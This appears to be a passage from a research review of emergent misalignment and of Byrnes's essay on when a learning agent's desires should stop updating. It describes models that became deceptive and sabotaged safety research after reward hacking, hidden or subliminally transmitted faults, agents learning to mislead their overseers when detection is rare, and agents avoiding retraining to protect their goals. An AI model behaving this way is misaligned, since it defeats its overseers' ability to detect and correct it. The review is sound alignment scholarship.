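Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested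 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so training data can cause broad misalignment without looking alarming.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a scorer that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned in several fields. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model has already learned, instead of teaching it a new character in detail.

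Edward Turner and colleagues also found the effect in small models, including some with as few as 0.5 billion weights. One of their models, with 14 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the questions and the scorer. Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not count a desire for more power alone as misaligned. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, says in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that researchers do not yet understand how the effect varies with a model's ability, but that larger models are not immune.

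Even within one model, the effect varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99 across questions (higher is better).

Emergent misalignment has held up better than some of the claims about it. Wang and colleagues found the misalignment easy to reverse. In their insecure-code model, 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this kind of recovery by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training.

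Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. A quick recovery could therefore partly reflect a superficial difference between datasets, though their study does not refute OpenAI's result because it covers one model and mainly one dataset.

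### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain emergent misalignment with their persona selection model. To predict text, a language model has to learn how a wide range of people and fictional characters write and behave. Post-training then selects and refines one of these learned characters, or personas, called the Assistant. When a user talks to the model, it writes the Assistant's lines.

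On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so training makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that answer to that message. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so training on that example makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Someone who writes insecure code for a teacher who asked for it is just being helpful, so training on that example should not have the same effect.

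A simplified calculation shows how much the request matters. Let $M$ be a malicious character and $H$ a helpful one. After $n$ independent examples of flawed code, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{data})}{P(H \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \left(\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid M)}{P(\text{flaw} \mid H)}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the odds that the character is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a benign one to add a flaw that nobody requested. Three examples make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and Marks and colleagues consider the claim that fine-tuning simply updates probabilities this way somewhat too strong for the evidence.

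The formula alone does not explain why narrow training changes behaviour broadly. An assistant that is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would fit the training data just as well as one that is malicious throughout, so the examples cannot change the odds between the two. Evans argues that the generally malicious assistant is more probable from the start, because pretraining text contains many characters who are bad in general and very few who are bad only when doing one kind of programming task.

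The same reasoning applies when no malice is involved. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Training on statements about a character can therefore have a similar effect to training on examples of its behaviour, as in the cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

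Developers can also use the persona selection model to decide which answers to train on. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep a system prompt confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it doesn't know of any system prompt, or to say that it can't reveal what the prompt contains. Both answers keep the secret, but only a liar would give the first, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

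Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments in support of their view, but one result doesn't fit it neatly. If documents about AI simply provided evidence about how AIs behave, the model given documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining should have ended up worse than the baseline, but it ended up better.

### Personas inside the model

If training selects a persona, the change should be visible in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from the model's activity on pretraining text.

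The researchers compared the average activity of each feature on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and shortlisted the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly. Strengthening these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

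The most influential feature was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its change in activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several other features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The reasoning of models rewarded for wrong answers gives more direct evidence, because it sometimes included references to adopting a "bad boy persona".

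However, no single feature accounts for all the misaligned behaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to write about control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for satire did increase them. "Misaligned" therefore covers several dispositions, whose proportions vary with the training data.

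Anthropic's researchers developed a simpler way to find such patterns. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes them as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. It collects the model's internal activity on answers with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other:

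$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activity, a long list of numbers, and $v$ is the persona vector. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activity as the model runs strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and suppresses it if $\alpha$ is negative. Developers can also measure how far the activity points along $v$ to see whether the trait is getting stronger during training or a conversation.

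The researchers found vectors for malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation all affected the same vectors. Marks and colleagues see this as support for their account, because a prompt can only select a character the model has already learned, and training appears to act through the same vectors.

Both methods are biased towards this conclusion. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that patterns a model learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than anything new it learns afterwards. Researchers may therefore mostly find the patterns that fit this conclusion. Evans adds that a persona vector lets researchers control a behaviour but doesn't explain the model's whole concept of, say, evil.

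### Forgetting, shared patterns and easy solutions

Emergent misalignment could also come from forgetting. Fine-tuning on new data can overwrite earlier safety training and bring back behaviour from pretraining, much as the theory of elasticity predicts. Zhang and colleagues found support for this when they trained models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A popular chemistry answer seems unlikely to suggest a malicious character, so forgetting may explain this result better.

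Two of OpenAI's results count against forgetting as the main cause. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training and so had little of it to forget. Fine-tuning on wrong answers misaligned this version about as much as it misaligned the ordinary one. Fine-tuning on correct artificial answers, which should also cause some forgetting, did not cause misalignment. OpenAI did see mild misalignment after training on harmless text written by people, but those models had also become slightly incoherent.

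Zhang and colleagues also compared the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models with those of the pretrained models they came from. The average correlation across questions was only about 0.3, so one model's scores explain about 9% of the variation in the other's. The correlation should be stronger if fine-tuning simply restored the pretrained behaviour, because the two models would then do badly on the same questions. Pretraining appears to influence which answers go wrong, without determining them.

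A more mechanical explanation is that the model represents different prompts in partly the same way. If its representations of a question about investments and a question about boredom overlap, an update that changes its answer to one will also change its answer to the other. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity on training and test prompts in similar directions. The model's activity on a test question before fine-tuning also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it answered afterwards. Overlapping representations could explain why fine-tuning affects some questions more than others, but not why the answers turn malicious.

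Research by Anna Soligo and colleagues suggests that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment because it fits the data more efficiently and is more stable. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice and tried to reach a narrow solution by changing the learning rate in different ways during training. No run learned the advice equally well while staying much better aligned on other subjects. These findings are compatible with the persona account, and Evans's argument about starting odds could explain them.

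A larger uncertainty is whether the Assistant persona accounts for everything a system does. Marks and colleagues compare two extremes. The model could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, or the Assistant could be a mask worn by something with aims that people may not recognise. In an experiment they describe, a user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. When the researchers had the model continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes similar probabilities, so post-training had affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

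Marks and colleagues do not think such results are conclusive. They note that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play at chess or Go from scratch, with no human characters to imitate, so more of it could make the persona account less useful. They had not seen this happen during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Side effects of character training

Character training gives a model traits that its developers want, but it may also give the model traits they don't want. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a preliminary draft by anonymous researchers, tested this on 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had trained on different constitutions. The researchers scored every version on every constitution, so they could see, for example, whether humour training had made a model more sycophantic.

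The scoring method, EigenBench, uses the models themselves as judges. Two models answer a moral dilemma, and a third decides which answer fits a given constitution better. The method gives more weight to judges whose own answers score well and converts the results into Elo ratings. Training on a constitution raised a model's rating on that constitution by 156 points on average.

The largest surprise was that the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the constitution for misalignment, which describes taking quiet pleasure in harming people, while the model trained on that constitution gained 115. A gain of 140 points means a model's underlying score is about 2.2 times the original's. Training on anything except goodness, including the loving constitution, also lowered the rating for goodness.

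When the researchers put the sarcastic constitution in a system prompt instead of training on it, the link between sarcasm and misalignment did not appear, and the judges tended to see the sarcasm as a performance. Marks and colleagues' account could explain the difference, because unprompted sarcasm suggests a sarcastic person, while sarcasm on request is evidence of obedience. The sarcasm features in OpenAI's misaligned models are independent evidence that sarcasm and misalignment are connected.

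This result is still weak evidence that sarcasm training makes a model dangerous. In one sample answer, the sarcastic model describes a plan for an AI to hide its control of traffic signals from city officials as "delightfully Orwellian", which a human reader could easily take as an objection. The method also assumes that models which fit a constitution well are good judges of it, and the researchers doubt that this holds for misalignment. They tested one small model on dilemmas about AI risk, and some of the 110 comparisons between different traits could look striking by chance.

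Dhoot and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence with their risk-averse agents, which became more inclined to take small rewards early. Other traits changed less consistently. On multiple-choice questions, power-seeking changed only modestly, wealth-seeking barely changed, and the desire to survive rose in some models and fell in others. If training selects a character, a model trained to be cautious should also acquire cautious people's other preferences. But this account is so loose that it could explain almost any related change after the fact, and it would be more useful if it predicted which traits would change.

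Evans expects narrow training in ethical behaviour to generalise much as harmful training does. Precision still matters, though. There are many ways to be misaligned and any of them is a problem, while a developer wants a particular combination of honesty, helpfulness and restraint, which a general push towards goodness may not produce.

### Learning to cheat

No responsible developer would deliberately train an assistant on thousands of insecure answers, but a model can learn reward hacking without anyone intending it. This makes reward hacking a more realistic route to emergent misalignment. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack.

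According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks and also became deceptive. In Evans's account, when a user asked about its goals, it reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible but that people would not like this. It then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on a real safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work.

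This matters more than a chatbot's remarks about ruling the world because the harm occurred in the kind of work companies use such models for. But the experiment was partly artificial, because the hints made the model more likely to discover the cheats. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found a narrower effect. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

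Narrow training can change behaviour broadly even when the task is harmless. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* cites experiments by Mia Taylor and colleagues in which models learned to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. Some then wrote fantasies about setting up dictatorships. The post argues that the models infer a role from their training, and that this explains the results better than general damage to their weights.

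If that is right, a developer might prevent the spread by changing what the cheating implies. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that makes the unwanted behaviour acceptable. For example, the instruction for a programming task might allow the model to exploit flaws in the tests. The developer removes the instruction after training. Marks and colleagues compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

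In the control for the insecure-code experiment, requesting insecure code prevented broad misalignment in the same way. Inoculation also stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour in Anthropic's study. The Decoder's headline indicates that strictly forbidding the cheats instead made the model more likely to sabotage and lie. The persona account can explain this difference, because a model that cheats with permission resembles someone playing along, while one that is rewarded for cheating despite a ban resembles someone who knowingly breaks rules.

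Inoculation has limits. The model still learns to cheat, and the developer has to know about the behaviour to mention it in the prompt. The misalignment may also remain hidden. Evans's team tested inoculation, further training on good data, and mixing good examples with the bad ones. All three made models look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

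To test mixed data, the team trained a model on recipes. The meat recipes were normal, but every recipe with fish or seafood contained a poisonous or otherwise harmful ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when a user asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when the user asked how to do so in the maritime industry. The normal recipes had confined the misalignment to topics connected with the sea, where a standard safety test was unlikely to find it.

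### Harmless-looking training data

A careful reviewer might have spotted the poisonous recipes, but Evans and his colleagues also built a dataset with nothing harmful in it. It had 90 answers to questions on topics such as a favourite soup or composer. Each answer would be true of many people, though together they fit Adolf Hitler. The researchers had kept politics out of the data, but a GPT model fine-tuned on it still gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. Similar training also led models to take on the personas of US presidents, including historical ones who appear much less in pretraining text.

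A few such facts are enough to identify someone. If each were true of one person in five and they were independent, 13 of them would fit only one person in about 1.2 billion. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect the harmful information, because it lies in the combination of answers. A reviewer who saw the whole set might recognise Hitler, but would probably miss a more obscure figure whom the model knows from pretraining.

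In subliminal learning, the training examples mean nothing to a reader, even taken together. Evans's team trained a teacher model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything associated with owls, then trained a student model on the remaining numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

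A simplified calculation shows why the shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small training step $\delta$ has increased the teacher's preference for owls. This step also slightly changes the numbers it generates, by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. A student that learns to match the teacher's new outputs, with squared error as its loss, changes its weights by

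$$\Delta w = \eta J^{\top} J \delta$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta w = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, and usually move towards them. Since $\delta$ was a step towards preferring owls, a small step in roughly the same direction tends to increase that preference. The argument holds for any prompts, including requests for random numbers. If the student comes from a different base model, its outputs depend on its weights in a different way and the guarantee no longer holds. Real training involves many larger steps, so the calculation shows how the effect can arise but not how strong it will be.

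The persona account does not explain this result well. Nothing about the numbers suggests an owl lover, and Evans reports similar effects in tiny neural networks that do not process language. Some of what a model learns from an example depends on the details of its weights rather than on the kind of person who might have written it.

Developers often train new models on text from older ones, as Anthropic does with conversations Claude generates from its constitution. If the older model has a hidden fault and the two models are closely related, the new one may pick up the fault even if developers remove every visibly bad output. The same problem can arise with data an agent collects after release, which a later section covers.

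Developers cannot assume that any given proportion of bad data is safe either. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, but with insecure code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of either dataset was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment tests.

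Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can therefore reveal changes that neither the data nor ordinary tests show. But Wang and colleagues chose that feature because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and a developer who doesn't know what has gone wrong has less information to guide that choice. Rao and colleagues tracked a different internal signal, a sudden change in the direction of the weight updates, and found that it did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

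Checking examples one by one is still worthwhile because it can catch insecure code and bad medical advice. But it cannot show how precisely training will change the model's behaviour, which also depends on how the examples combine, what the prompts imply and which model is trained on them. Developers also have to test the trained model, including with prompts that resemble parts of its training data. Even then, they must guess which resemblances matter. For example, few people who reviewed a set of recipes would think to test the model with questions about careers at sea.

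## When a continually learning agent should stop updating its desires

When a system goes on learning from rewards after release, its developer has to decide whether its desires should stop changing at some stage. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes warns that if the desires keep adjusting to the reward, they will come to fit its errors too. He also warns that they may make little sense in later situations if they stop changing.

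Byrnes, who works on AI safety at Astera, writes about brain-like AI, a kind of reinforcement-learning (RL) agent that nobody has built. His argument draws on neuroscience, thought experiments and experience with earlier RL agents. He reports no findings about language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he calls language models profoundly different from this agent because they get almost all their abilities by imitating human text (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

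### Learning facts and acquiring desires

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's picture of the brain as a learning subsystem that changes with experience and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies goals and rewards. In his hypothetical AI, programmers write the reward function. The equivalent function in humans makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

Decisions depend on both beliefs and desires. This AI has one algorithm that learns about the world from its senses and uses what it knows to plan, and another that adjusts its desires according to the rewards it receives. The first kind of learning is like hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, which gives a person a belief but no new desire. The second is like trying a new activity, finding it very pleasant, and wanting to do it again.

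Byrnes thinks an agent has to keep learning about the world to achieve anything important, so he considers pausing only the updates to its desires. This might make the agent less capable, because habits also depend on those updates. He expects planning to make up for much of the loss, and suggests developers could keep any new desires too weak to override the ones that matter for safety.

A simple rule for updating a desire is

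$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $V$ is how much the agent values an action, $r$ is the reward it has just received, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Each update moves $V$ part of the way towards $r$.

Suppose an agent reports on its work to its employers. It values honest reporting at 8 and misleading them at −2. A misleading report brings a reward of 10 if nobody notices and −10 if somebody does, and people notice 5% of the time. The average reward for misleading is therefore 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 8 the agent expects from honesty.

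With $\alpha = 0.1$, and using average rewards for simplicity, the first misleading report raises the value of misleading from −2 to −0.9 and the second raises it to 0.09. After $n$ trials it is

$$V_n = 9 - 11 \times 0.9^n$$

This value passes 8 after 23 trials, and an agent that chooses the action it values most will then routinely mislead people. If the developer stops the updates after 10 trials, the value stays near 5.2 and the agent keeps reporting honestly.

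The value changes less smoothly when the agent learns from individual rewards. If somebody notices a misleading report when the value is 8, the value drops to 6.2, but seven unnoticed reports bring it back above 8. Better checking would help more. If people noticed over 10% of misleading reports, the average reward for misleading would be below 8 and honesty would keep the higher value, unless the agent became better at hiding what it did.

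The agent's value for misleading changes only if the agent explores, which means sometimes trying an action it does not currently prefer. An agent that always chose the action it values most would stay honest, and its value for misleading would remain at −2. If the agent misleads at random in one report in a hundred, 23 trials take about 2,300 reports, so a short test before release could easily miss the change.

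Byrnes has in mind a fuller method called temporal-difference learning, which also counts the value that the agent predicts for the situation it reaches next:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. Suppose a misleading report earns no immediate reward but leads to a larger budget, which the agent values at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value the agent assigns to writing the report moves towards 9. The agent can learn to want to mislead people even though nobody has directly rewarded a misleading report.

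### Too much updating

The agent in this example has learned correctly, but the reward is flawed because misleading people brings more reward than honesty. Byrnes uses the term "over-sculpting" for updates that fit an agent's desires so closely to the reward that the agent exploits such flaws. The result is specification gaming, as when GPT-4o flattered its users, but a more capable agent would have more ways to do it. Byrnes suggests that an agent rewarded partly through human feedback might kidnap people's families to force them to give good ratings. An agent rewarded partly for signs of happiness might alter people to make them show more of those signs.

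Blocking one exploit does not stop the learning algorithm from pushing the agent towards others. Byrnes compares the algorithm to a river that will find its way to the sea, and he challenges readers to write a reward function for human well-being that an agent could not exploit. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he adds that anyone who built RL agents in the 2010s knows how readily they maximise an objective by whatever means work. That experience supports his view of what such algorithms tend to do, but it is weaker evidence about how far a future agent would go, because the earlier agents mostly acted in games and simulations.

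### Too little updating

If the updates stop early, the agent's desires stop improving and they fail in new situations. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting. The video-game agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin had this problem, and more training on levels with the coin elsewhere would have corrected it.

One difficulty is path-dependence, meaning that the desires an agent ends up with depend on the order of its experiences. Suppose two copies of the reporting agent have the same reward function, but when their developer stops the updates, one has misled people five times and values doing so at 2.5, while the other has misled people 30 times and values it at 8.5. Only the first will stay honest. If the updates had continued and both copies had kept exploring, both values would have approached 9, so the developer could at least have predicted the outcome from the reward.

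Byrnes regards path-dependence as the minor problem. He expects early experience to matter little in an agent that keeps learning. For example, a mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell unlearns this when the cheese stops coming. Huang and colleagues' relearning experiment showed that language models can depend more on their history than this example suggests.

Byrnes worries more about concept extrapolation, which means applying a concept to situations unlike those in which the agent learned it. Developers want an AI to care about things like flourishing or helpfulness, and these concepts are loose bundles of associations that change as the agent learns more about the world. A desire for flourishing could therefore stay just as strong while coming to favour different things.

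The associations behind a concept like helping agree in familiar cases but can conflict when new options arise. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by helping and conflict with the rest. A person would think it over and consult their own moral feelings. An AI's response would depend on its code. Byrnes can imagine it forming a preference almost at random, disliking every option and doing nothing, or building new concepts that it doesn't care about at all.

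He thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is largely another word for "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept appears to extend easily to new cases. An AI without human social instincts would have only the associations to rely on.

Some researchers hope to avoid this by giving an AI a desire defined so precisely that its meaning could not change. Byrnes does not rule this out, but he knows of no suitable concept. Such a concept would have to stay precise in any future that the AI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other, out-of-control AIs.

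*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* sets a lower standard. It argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they lead it to behave safely whenever it actually gets a chance to go rogue. An AI could then have an odd idea of flourishing without doing harm. The essay concedes that some worries remain. For example, an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't forbid.

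This lower standard is harder to meet for a system that keeps learning and taking on new work than for one with a narrow job, because the range of dangerous inputs it faces keeps growing. Researchers disagree about how bad a failure of concept extrapolation would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a good future that falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes expects the failures to be blatant, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

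### Why stopping early may not help

Machine-learning textbooks recommend early stopping to prevent a different problem, overfitting. A model that trains for too long on a small dataset starts to memorise accidental details of the data. The general pattern is usually simpler, so the model learns it first, and training can be stopped before the model memorises the details.

The same approach would work on desires if an agent learned the intended desire before the unwanted one. AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a hopeful version of this in *Alignment by Default* (2020). A system that learns from data about human values could learn the values themselves, or it could learn how people collected the data and predict their mistakes too. The second fits the data better but is more complicated, so Wentworth suggested that adding noise to the training might favour the values themselves.

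Byrnes doubts that the intended desire is always the simpler one. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the agent to track what other people believe. He is fairly sure that the agent would learn the second one first, because people visibly become annoyed when they discover someone has misled them. Stopping updates early would then preserve the wrong desire. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he makes the same point about approval, arguing that coming across as honest is easier to learn than being honest.

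Stopping after ten trials worked for the reporting agent only because it already valued honesty at 8 and disliked misleading people. Suppose instead that both values start at zero and the agent tries honest and misleading reports equally often, earning an average of 8 for honest ones and 9 for misleading ones. After one trial of each, it values honesty at 0.8 and misleading at 0.9. Misleading stays ahead from then on, so the developer would have no good time to stop.

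Wentworth's idea still applies where the intended concept is simpler, and researchers could test which concept a system learns first. Li, Phuong and Tan's experiment is somewhat encouraging because GPT-4.1 learned something broader than admitting factual errors. But GPT-4.1 had already learned a great deal about honesty from human text, whereas Byrnes's agent would not have.

Language-model developers also limit change by penalising a model for moving away from a reference model. Byrnes considers this a separate matter because the penalty restrains behaviour instead of desires. He also expects useful advanced AI to find strategies that nobody has tried, which a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour would prevent.

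### Inserting a desire and protecting it

If stopping every update is too crude, developers could try to stop or limit only some of them. One option is a plan that Byrnes published in 2023. Developers would search the AI's internal workings for a concept such as human flourishing and edit the AI to strongly desire whatever matches it. They would then change the updating algorithm so that this desire could never fade and no other could become comparably strong.

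In the reporting example, the developer might fix the value of honesty at 8 and cap every other value at 6. The value of misleading people would still rise, but no higher than 6. The advantage over freezing every value is that the agent could continue to acquire tastes and habits.

Wentworth made a similar proposal, *Just Retarget the Search*, in 2022. He expects an advanced AI to develop a single structure containing both its beliefs and its desires, whereas Byrnes expects the two to be separate from the start, which would make the desires easier to find and edit.

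Byrnes called his own version a plan for "mediocre alignment" and has since become more pessimistic about it. The cap protects only the strength of the desire, so what the agent counts as flourishing, or as an honest report, can still change when its understanding of the world changes.

### Avoiding experiences that would change it

An agent might also limit the updates itself by avoiding the experiences that would cause them. Byrnes has never smoked because he thinks he might well enjoy it and doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. The reporting agent would be doing the same if it never tried deception because it foresaw that succeeding would make it like deceiving people. Its value for misleading would then stay at −2 even though the updating algorithm was still running.

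Foreseeing and avoiding temptation is good if the agent already has the desires its developers intended, because it protects those desires from a faulty reward. If the agent has other desires, the same behaviour keeps the developers from correcting them. Some researchers call this behaviour "exploration hacking", but Byrnes finds the name misleading because it makes it sound bad in every case.

A sufficiently capable agent could take more direct measures, such as changing its own learning rate, building a successor with different updating code, or adding a step for inspecting each change to its desires and rejecting the ones it dislikes. People have little experience with anything like this, because altering a brain is much harder than altering a program.

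### Would an agent protect its goals?

An agent that wants something to happen in the distant future has reason to resist changes to that desire, because it can usually do more to bring the outcome about if it keeps wanting it. Byrnes imagines a man who is years into a project to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug or a meditation course that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because accepting would make him abandon the project. The same argument applies to almost any long-term goal, good or bad, so researchers call preserving one's desires an instrumentally convergent sub-goal.

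Byrnes considers goal preservation a very strong default but not a certainty, because an agent can also have desires that lead it to accept or seek change. People are wary of brainwashing, and a radical teenager may tell friends, "Shoot me if I ever become conservative." Yet many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think of themselves as wiser. Byrnes thinks this example shows that intelligent, ambitious and self-aware agents do not always protect their present goals, even if a cynic would say that these people had no choice and are making the best of it.

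A commenter on the essay doubts that this would hold for an AI much more intelligent than any human. The commenter suggests that ordinary people may accept changes to their goals because they don't pursue those goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter also says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tried to design an agent without an incentive to protect its goals and found it unexpectedly hard. Researchers have observed language models acting to preserve preferences from earlier training.

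The commenter also points out that having a desire does not always give an agent a reason to keep it. Someone who dislikes the smell of a passage on their quickest route to work may happily wear a mask, which removes the discomfort and lets them keep using the route. Similarly, if an agent's honesty is only a momentary discomfort at misleading people, its long-term goals could lead it to find a way to avoid feeling that discomfort. A desire to remain honest in the future would give it a reason to reject that plan. Goal protection could therefore preserve an agent's ambitions better than its scruples, unless those scruples also concern its future behaviour.

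### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A third way to limit updates depends on what the reward function can detect. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. He argues that behaviourist rewards would lead a brain-like AI to scheme, because an undetected lie and an honest answer can earn the same reward.

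Human compassion is his main example of the alternative. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers him a button. If he presses it, an alien too far away for him ever to meet gets a speck of dust in its eye, and 100,000 people are spared HIV. He would press it. The being comes back every day with a worse offer. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and give his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

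An AI in a laboratory might similarly break a small rule without anyone noticing, benefit from it, and gradually learn that breaking rules undetected is rewarding. Byrnes does not learn this from the button because he finds the thought of suffering aliens unpleasant. His brain supplies a negative reward whether or not anyone finds out.

Byrnes proposes that this works partly because the brain pauses some of its learning. Innate circuits that respond to faces, voices and touch train a detector to recognise when a person is present. The detector also responds when someone thinks about a person. If it kept learning when no one was there, it might learn not to respond to such thoughts. He suggests that its learning rate falls to zero at those times, so that people do not gradually stop caring about absent friends.

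Pausing updates to an agent's desires has drawbacks. If just thinking about a spider frightens someone, the fear itself can act as confirmation that spiders are frightening. Even thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not correct the fear, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that he had overstated the connection between paused updates and kindness. Pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. In the button story, it matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy.

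Suppose the reporting agent loses 4 points whenever it recognises that it is misleading someone, whether or not anyone notices. The average reward for misleading falls from 9 to 5, so further updating never raises the value of misleading above 8. The developer no longer has to choose the right moment to stop the updates, but she needs a reliable way to detect when the agent recognises that it is misleading someone. If the detector keeps learning, what it classifies as misleading may change, but if it stops learning, the agent may come to think in ways the detector does not recognise.

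Rewarding the right thoughts is also difficult. Byrnes believes that rewarding curiosity, which depends on what an agent is thinking, makes misalignment worse. A reward for thinking that people are happy could lead a powerful AI to drug everyone. People want approval, which makes them take pride in being honest or kind, but the same desire could lead an AI to manipulate people into admiring it. Byrnes thinks an AI's pride in its own honesty could survive even when it is far more powerful than the people around it, but only if its developers balance the rewards correctly.

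Compassion does not reliably restrain humans either. Another commenter on the original essay estimated that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and argued that fear of punishment and dependence on others explain much of people's good behaviour. Byrnes agrees, but for his purposes it is enough that some people would refuse, since this shows that such a motivation is possible.

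### Learning morality from culture

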